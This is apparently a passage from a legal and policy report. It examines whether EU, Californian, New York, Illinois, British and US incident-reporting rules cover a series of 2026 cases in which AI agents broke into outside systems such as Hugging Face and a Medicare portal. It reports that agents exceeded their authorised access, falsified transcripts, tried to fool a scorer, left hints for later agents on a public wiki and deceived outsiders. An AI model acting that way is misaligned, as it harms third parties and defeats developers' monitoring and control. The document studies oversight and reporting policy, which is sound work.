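These deadlines are outer limits. Under Article 73, a provider must report as soon as it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. The 15-day period starts when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The Code's deadlines start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The Code also applies when the company only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm.

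Serious cybersecurity breaches are the most important category for agents. They include cyberattacks and the removal of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), whether by a thief or by the model itself. A company has five days to send its first report. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the contents of these reports, which include a timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's involvement and an analysis of the root cause, which the first report can leave out.

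Article 73 allows reports in stages too. It also requires a provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This rule would be even more useful for agents, because their developers can change or switch off a model within minutes.

The Code also asks signatories to look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a way to report them. But these sources would not have revealed the Medicare break-in, because only people at OpenAI could have known about it.

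### What the Code means for signatories and others

Article 55 remains the legal duty even for companies that sign the Code, which is not law but a way to show compliance. A signatory that reports a breach on the fourth day can cite the Code as evidence that it avoided undue delay. If it waits until the fortieth day, it has broken its own commitment and would have trouble defending the delay, but any fine would be for breaching the Act.

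A company that hasn't signed the Code has the same legal duty as one that has, but must show compliance in another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. It could argue that reporting a complicated break-in within ten days was fast enough. The Commission could use the Code's five-day deadline as a benchmark, but not as a binding limit.

Most of the companies involved in the 2026 incidents have signed. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta, which disclosed a test incident in August, has not signed.

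### What applies in December 2026

The two duties are now on different timetables. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments from July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, which the postponed rules define, so no company appears to owe an Article 73 report yet.

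The Omnibus did not postpone Article 55. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the article's duties, including incident reporting, have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Hugging Face break-in and the start of AISI's incident both came in the last weeks before that, when companies already had to report incidents but the Commission could not yet fine them.

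### Does the Act cover a model under test?

Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* argues that this leaves the break-in outside the Act, because the model was unreleased and the test internal. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports this view because, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, it excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before release. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, the lead negotiator on the Act, also believe the exemption applies. They argue that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and want the gap closed.

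The Commission rejects this reading. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a provider's loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. The Commission also told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement.

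The Act's wording partly supports the Commission. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, which would make little sense if development always fell outside the Act. The exclusion in Article 2(8) also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exception applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. It seems a poor fit, since the Act uses "testing in real-world conditions" for planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its agents contained.

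The Commission's reading is most convincing for a model that a company is preparing to release, and harder to apply to a research model that never reached the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around ideas such as "placing on the market". Only the EU's courts can settle the question, and no company appears to have brought it before them.

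OpenAI may not have been able to rely on the exemption for work before release in any case, because another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, powered some of the agents. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, describe only the other model as unreleased, and the exemption would not cover Sol if it was already on the EU market. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the break-in but that future incidents may escape the duty. An identical attack by the research model alone could escape it. The outside investigators' estimates imply that Sol powered about 35 of the 700 attacking agents, and it would be odd if the duty to report a break-in of this size depended on those 35.

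### Is unauthorised access enough?

The agents gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems and copied four private code repositories. This does not clearly fit any of the four results in Article 3(49). Nobody died or fell ill. Even if Hugging Face counts as critical infrastructure, the company shut the agents out within days, so the disruption does not seem to have been irreversible. Copying the code is not obviously a large-scale interference with fundamental rights.

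Harm to property is the closest match. Private code has commercial value, and a company that lost control of its systems has to spend money securing them again. But the owner of copied code still has the original, and the draft guidance's emphasis on permanent damage further weakens the case for calling this property harm. A company could therefore argue in good faith that the break-in fell below the statutory threshold.

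That is much harder to argue under the Code, because a serious cybersecurity breach needs no lasting damage, and administrator-level access to another company's live systems is serious by any ordinary standard. But a voluntary code can't extend the legal duty, so a signatory that ignored the five-day deadline might answer that the incident was never a "serious incident" under the Act. The Commission could close much of this gap between the two texts by stating in final guidance, for models as well as high-risk systems, that unauthorised control of an outsider's system counts as serious harm to property.

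Even then, smaller intrusions would still be hard to classify. Latham & Watkins note that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, which gives companies some freedom to decide what is serious. Creating one small test file on a government server, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia, might not qualify.

The five-day reporting period for the Hugging Face incident would have started by 20 July, when OpenAI had strong evidence that its models were involved, and ended by 25 July. OpenAI seems to have met the deadline. It went public on 21 July, and TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI* quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission before going public.

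Anthropic had found its first three incidents by 24 July, so its five days to report them ended on 29 July, and it published on 30 July. The official's statement doesn't show whether the Commission heard by the deadline. The official also described the contacts as bilateral and said the Commission would consider whether it needed more formal steps, so these early messages may not have been formal incident reports.

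### The AI Security Institute's incident under the same rules

AISI had no duty to report its July incident to the AI Office. Article 55 applies to model providers, and AISI did not develop or sell the seven models it tested. Even if Article 73 had applied in practice, it would not have required a report, because the agents were not high-risk systems. AISI's status as a British public body makes an EU duty even less likely, but a private testing company in Paris would also have had no duty under Article 55. The Act's rules for powerful models do not cover evaluators who run them with their safeguards off.

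Any duty would therefore have fallen on Anthropic, for Mythos 5, and on OpenAI, for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testing exemption would protect them less than it might protect OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, because the exemption ends once a company places a model on the market, no matter who runs later tests. Whether it applies to Mythos 5 depends on whether Anthropic had made the model commercially available in the EU by late July.

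The two companies probably would not have had to report, because of the harm threshold. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and it would be hard to call the agent's brief access to an outsider's isolated environment a serious breach. The EU rules set no deadline for reporting near misses, including the most elaborate deception of the summer.

If the attack had succeeded, the providers would have depended on AISI to tell them. OpenAI's five-day reporting period would have started only on 3 August, when AISI told it, and AISI could have waited longer without breaking any EU rule. Contracts between developers and testers could prevent such delays by requiring testers to warn developers within a day. The Commission could ask for such terms when it assesses how a company uses outside evaluators.

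### What companies have told Brussels

Companies' reports to the AI Office aren't public, so people learn about them from spokespeople and journalists, whose accounts conflict.

| Incident | Report to the AI Office, from public accounts |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI) | Yes |
| Test incidents (Anthropic) | Yes, though which ones is not public |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Disputed |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | No formal report by 18 September |
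| AISI's incident (Anthropic and OpenAI) | Unknown |

The wiki case involved DseWiki, a collaborative site for German software developers. Four security researchers found that 3,103 agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had made 14,666 edits to its pages between 11 May and 2 July 2026. The agents used the site to store results and leave hints for later agents, and some tried to exploit its security flaws.

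On 7 September, Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* presented this as a report on the wiki incident. But his words in ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) do not identify which incident the report covered, and he declined to say when it had arrived. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier may have been referring to the Hugging Face report, which would explain the contradiction.

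The RubyGems case is clearer. In September, independent researchers revealed that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. They said some agents had looked for a way to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claim about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report.

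Euractiv's headline describes this as a failure to follow the rules, but its article acknowledges that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. If OpenAI's description is right, the company probably had nothing to report under Article 3(49). Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret the reporting duty narrowly, since the break-in it did report was also its most serious incident. The company first decides whether an incident is serious, and the AI Office can challenge that decision only if it learns about the incident some other way.

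### The Commission's requests for information

The Commission used its new powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information in August. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents model providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

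One set of questions, about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data, and it also covered copyright. As Mondaq describes them, neither set was specifically about incidents.

Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". For some AI systems that the AI Office oversees, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Requests to providers of general-purpose models fall under Article 91 instead, and the Act allows fines for not complying with them. The title therefore probably doesn't make an answer optional.

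On 14 October, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. Summarising that report in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) writes that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office had found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions, this time specifically about the incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Office asked how many there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were responsible. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press.

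One reason for this, according to Virkkunen, is that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A deadline can't fix that, but Article 55 requires companies to keep track of serious incidents, so the Commission could ask how they search old test records, how much they have covered and what their filters would miss. The answers would help it judge whether a company with few reports has had few incidents or has not searched thoroughly.

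The AI Office may not have the staff to check the answers. It employs about 125 people, according to The New Indian Express, and Benifei considers that nowhere near enough. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, had reserved the right to interview their employees, and had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel may be the most useful of these for incidents that a company has decided not to report.

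In November Virkkunen said that the Commission always starts with requests for information and can also open investigations. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced formal proceedings or a fine over any of the incidents.

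## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" since 1 January 2026. It was the only American state with such a requirement in force that year. On 10 August, four weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a state official told legislators that the break-in did not qualify as a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois have passed laws that borrow heavily from California's and take effect on 1 January 2027.

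### How California's law works

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. A "large frontier developer" is one that also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

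Most of the law's duties apply only to companies that meet both thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the state can fine only the large ones for failing to do so. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report in confidence. Cal OES must review the developers'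 reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

Under SB 53, a report needs only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. A developer could fit this into one paragraph. The law does not require the report to include the agent's instructions, tools or permissions, or the cause of the incident, and it gives Cal OES no express power to demand logs. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. The law does not require it to tell the victim.

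The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The law does not expressly require the office to publish this report.

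Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries could alert the state to a problem before it causes an incident, but they are confidential too, and each company writes its own.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

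- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changes to or removal of them, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

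A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

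The requirement of death or bodily injury excludes most of what AI agents do wrong, because they work on computers and the damage is usually to data, systems or money. If an unreleased model copied its own weights to a server abroad and its developer could not shut the copy down, it would be one of the most alarming AI incidents so far. The first and third categories would still not cover it unless it killed or injured someone. The fourth might cover it if the model had deceived its developer to escape.

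Late amendments to California's law limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The San Francisco Public Press reported critics' complaints that such changes left loopholes. The law's whistleblower chapter still has a wider version of the first category that includes damage to property. That version helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it does not widen what a company must report.

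The exclusion for evaluations applies only to the fourth category, and only when the evaluation was meant to elicit deception of the developer. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes the exclusion too broadly when it says the reporting rules cover incidents that happen outside an evaluation. The exclusion makes sense for tests meant to elicit deception, such as AISI's sabotage evaluation. A hacking test has a different purpose, so the exclusion should not cover an agent that deceives its developer during one.

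The exclusion still has two problems. A company describes the purpose of its own tests, so it could describe a hacking test as partly a test of honesty. The exclusion also has no exception for an agent that starts deceiving its developer in a qualifying test and then reaches a real system outside the test.

Unlike EU law, SB 53 does not exempt models that have not reached the market. The reporting form has a question about internal use, so the legislature evidently had such use in mind. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack would therefore be a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. OpenAI does not appear to have published the figure.

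### The 2026 incidents under each category

The table applies the four categories to the main incidents of 2026, on the assumption that the models were above the computing threshold.

| Incident | Model weights | Catastrophic harm | Loss of control | Deception of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | No | No | No, since nobody was hurt | Uncertain |
| Incidents in Irregular's tests | No | No | No, since nobody was hurt | Probably not |
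| Medicare portal | No | No | No, since nobody was hurt | No |
| AISI's July incident | No | No | No, since nobody was hurt | Probably not |

The first three categories are easy to apply because no public account of these incidents describes a death, a bodily injury, or damage close to $1 billion.

It therefore makes no difference whether the developers had lost control of their agents, which is disputed. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objecting to the phrase "loss of control". She argued that people were confusing autonomy with faulty reward functions, in a task OpenAI had given the models and equipped them to do. SB 53 does not define the phrase, so a court might have to settle this argument if an agent injured someone.

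The fourth category is the only one that might cover the Hugging Face break-in. The agents' falsified transcripts and attempts to fool the scorer look like deception of the developer. OpenAI could reply that the falsified entries never reached its monitors' logs, but a failed attempt may be enough, because the law refers to deceptive techniques used "to subvert" controls, which seems to describe a purpose. The scorer may also count as a control if it is meant to check how an agent got its answer.

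It is harder to say whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, which is one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition, and OpenAI itself called the incident "unprecedented". But the damage was tiny compared with $1 billion, and the falsified records were a small part of what the agents did. A court could reasonably decide either way. A cautious company would have filed a report, since it would have needed only one paragraph and would have remained confidential.

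The later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure may fit the fourth category better, because its target was the developer. Whether those agents used deception is not public.

In the incidents from Irregular's tests, the known deception, such as Mythos 5's malicious package, targeted outsiders. The model's reasoning might also have misled Anthropic's monitor, but there is no good evidence that the model wrote it for that purpose. The answer is only "probably not" because much less is public about the incidents involving OpenAI, Meta and Google. Irregular had no duty of its own, since it tests frontier models but does not train them.

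The Medicare agent got round the Australian government's controls, not OpenAI's, and the agent in AISI's test lied to members of the public. California's deception category covers only deception of the company that developed the model, so it doesn't cover deception of a government or the public.

Even if the Medicare break-in had qualified for reporting under SB 53, Australia might not have learned of it sooner, because the law does not expressly allow Cal OES to pass reports to foreign governments. OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August, so its report to Cal OES would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia.

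### Did any company report?

No SB 53 report about a 2026 incident appears to be public, and the state does not appear to have confirmed receiving one. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. An office spokesperson later said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement shows whether OpenAI filed a report anyway.

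The reports are confidential, so the lack of public ones is weak evidence that none exist. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The 2027 report may provide the first count. If the count is zero, readers won't be able to tell whether companies had no incidents to report or failed to report them.

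Snow answered 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings, so the state made its public judgement before the evidence about falsified transcripts came out. That evidence matters most for the fourth category. Cal OES does not appear to have announced that it has reconsidered.

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, describes agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat AI companies' security protocols. This is close to the wording of the fourth category, although the passage does not mention deception. The order also asked officials and outside experts to consider a wider definition of critical safety incidents. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the Hugging Face attack as an example of what the new definition would include, so the governor's office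 apparently agreed with Snow that the existing definition did not cover it.

The recommendations were due by 16 November. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that they could be the basis for a special legislative session, which Newsom had suggested he might call. The recommendations do not appear to have been public by early December, and the definition in SB 53 had not changed.

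### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) began as a broader law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 used the term "safety incident", which could include a model acting without a user's request or a critical failure of technical controls. The event did not have to hurt anyone, but it had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face break-in would have been much more likely to qualify under this test than under California's.

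Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a law closer to California's SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she reportedly threatened to veto New York's bill or replace its entire text with SB 53's. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise that adopted much of California's text but kept some of New York's provisions. Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026.

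*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that the final Act keeps a 72-hour deadline, compared with California's 15 days. Reports go to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Davis Polk notes that a new office within the department will administer the Act and enforce some of its provisions. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

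The shorter deadline would not have helped with most of the 2026 incidents, because the amended Act probably would not have required companies to report them. The Act follows California's template for defining incidents, so it would probably have covered the same ones as California's law. It is uncertain whether that law covers the Hugging Face incident. It probably doesn't cover the incidents in Irregular's and AISI's tests, and it doesn't cover the Medicare incident.

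New York's new office, however, can make rules and may be able to explain how the definition applies to agents. For example, it could state that falsifying a transcript counts as subverting the developer's monitoring. It probably could not remove a requirement of death or injury that the legislature wrote into the law. SB 53 gives Cal OES no similar express power over the definition.

### Illinois adds audits

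Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in early July 2026, a few days before the Hugging Face attack. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the act's definitions closely follow those in the California and New York laws. The act would therefore probably leave out the same incidents as those laws.

Illinois defines the start of the reporting period better than California does. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a company must report within 72 hours of learning facts that establish a reasonable belief that the incident occurred. California's period starts on "discovering" the incident, which leaves a company more room to keep investigating first. Illinois companies report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. As in California, a company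 has 24 hours to warn an authority if lives are in imminent danger.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
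| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes, every year |

The main addition is an annual audit, in which an independent auditor must assess whether a large developer has complied with the law. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the report must cover any material deviations, the company's internal controls and the auditor's conflicts of interest. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward.

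The audits could make reporting more reliable, though they do not change which incidents a company must report. An auditor could ask how the company searches its old test records, who decides whether an incident qualifies, and what that person knew at the time. A compulsory audit would make it harder for a company to keep such questions out of scope, as OpenAI did with its outside investigators. The public would still see only the redacted answers, perhaps a year after the event. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, many of the law's main duties begin only in 2028.

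### California's rules for auditors

California has chosen to regulate auditors before requiring audits. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills on the subject. Neither changes the definition, deadline or recipient of an incident report under SB 53.

AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes this as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Auditors cannot assess their own earlier work or have interests that would impair their objectivity, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. They must keep their reports for at least ten years.

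SB 813 creates a voluntary status, "independent verification organisation", for auditors that can show expertise in AI risks. Companies do not have to hire one. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, a previous audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq describes the exact meaning of this phrase as unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in the company's favour.

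Newsom's September order brought the preparations forward. The state must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

These rules may not apply to investigations like the one at OpenAI. METR and Redwood's researchers did not assess whether OpenAI had complied with California law, so such work probably isn't a covered AI audit, and the researchers would not have to register or meet the independence rules. California would have to extend those rules to investigations for them to apply after an incident.

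CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quoted Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that industry should not "simply grade its own homework". The two laws ensure that qualified independent assessors will be available, but companies can still decline to use them.

### Should more incidents count?

A high threshold has some advantages. Cal OES is an emergency agency, and if it receives only a few reports it can take each one seriously. The legislature also wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies whose models are less advanced.

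*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the law's general approach. It argues that companies hold much of the expertise and should design their own safety practices, while the government gathers evidence and checks their claims. But it also says California will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One contributor to the report has since joined Cal OES, and others have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI.

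Critics argue that the threshold defeats the law's purpose. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI had also opposed it, but in August 2026 the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" and that its proposals mentioned monitoring models for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

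The critics have the better argument, because AI agents carried out several break-ins in the law's first year and there was no clear duty to report any of them. Requiring a report whenever an agent takes unauthorised action against an outsider would cover all the incidents in the table above. The number of reports would rise but would probably be manageable, judging by the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI had notified by October. Cal OES would still need staff who could tell which reports were urgent.

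Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident", which most needs updating.

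### Who should see the reports?

SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential on the ground that publishing one could endanger the public or hinder the response to an incident. This is reasonable when a report describes an unfixed security flaw, and companies may also write more frankly if journalists cannot request the reports.

However, the rule lasts indefinitely and applies to the whole report. CalMatters (2025) warned that even legislators might receive reports redacted to protect trade secrets. Confidential reports also do little for other developers. A yearly summary without names would have come too late to warn OpenAI about the open connection in Irregular's tests. California could keep the full reports confidential but let Cal OES send prompt, anonymised warnings to companies that might have the same problem.

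Confidentiality also makes it harder to tell whether companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Events have largely supported this view. The public has learned most of what it knows about the 2026 incidents from victims, researchers, reporters and the companies' own announcements, and apparently none of it from reports under SB 53.

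### Three states, one template

Companies often object to having different rules in each state. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two auditing bills partly because they would add to regulatory fragmentation, Xinhua reported. Hochul, by contrast, called the RAISE Act part of a "unified benchmark" with California's law.

Hochul's description is more accurate for incident reporting. A developer could meet all three deadlines by writing one report within 72 hours and sending it to four offices, which is a small burden for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws apply to any frontier developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, wherever it is based.

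New York and Illinois have also copied the gap in California's definition. Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the three laws, responded jointly to the Hugging Face break-in in early September. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they asked the leading companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of AI development, which outsiders would verify. Such a pact would not make an incident reportable. If only California widens its definition, companies will have to report some incidents to Cal OES but not to the other two states.

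## Proposals for national and international reporting

At the start of December 2026, neither British law nor American federal law required a developer to tell anyone that its AI agent had attacked an outsider. Such a duty has wide support. OpenAI asked Congress in September for national rules that include incident reporting, according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants prompt reporting to be part of an international agreement in 2027. There is much less agreement on which incidents companies should report and who should investigate them.

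### What existing law offers

Congress has not agreed on a federal framework for AI, so state laws and "general purpose statutes" govern the technology, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (July 2026). Britain also relies on general laws and has no equivalent of California's reporting rules.

Like Australia's law on computer intrusions, Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act oblige nobody to warn the victim, and they generally apply only if a person intended the unauthorised access. A prosecutor might still have a case against someone who learned of an attack and deliberately let it continue.

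Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that criminal laws which depend on human intent are hard to apply to AI agents. He thought laws on negligence, defective products and unfair business practices might apply, but he expected "a lot of confusing case law" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He urged senators to consider strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not careless, where an agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Most of the 2026 incidents caused none of these, so such a rule would not cover them.

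A lawsuit filed in California on 29 September may provide an early test. A group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under the state's computer-access law. It wants an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". The group was not the victim of the break-in, so it may first have to show that it has a right to sue. If the case goes ahead, the court could make OpenAI hand over internal records that the company's outside investigators never saw. But lawsuits are slow, and they can only deal with break-ins that have become known.

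Laws on data breaches and cyberattacks do require reports, mostly from the organisation that was attacked. British data protection law gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the Information Commissioner, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. Operators of essential services, such as water and energy companies, have the same deadline for serious disruptions. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours and extend the rules to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

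The United States has no general federal law on data breaches. It has rules for particular sectors, and every state has its own breach law. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. A 2022 law directs the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report major attacks within 72 hours.

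These duties would not have revealed the Medicare break-in, because the victim had not noticed it. Even a victim that notices an attack may be unable to tell a criminal's agent from one that has exceeded its instructions. In Britain, Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that he gave no breakdown. If developers also had to report, officials could compare the two sets of reports and might match an unexplained attack to a developer's records.

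Consumer protection law allows the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to demand documents from companies and act against unfair or deceptive practices. It could, for example, pursue a developer that told customers its tests were securely contained when it knew they were not. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

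Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover for treating consumers unfairly. But the maintainers whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive in July were not dealing with Anthropic as consumers, so this power would have been of little use to them.

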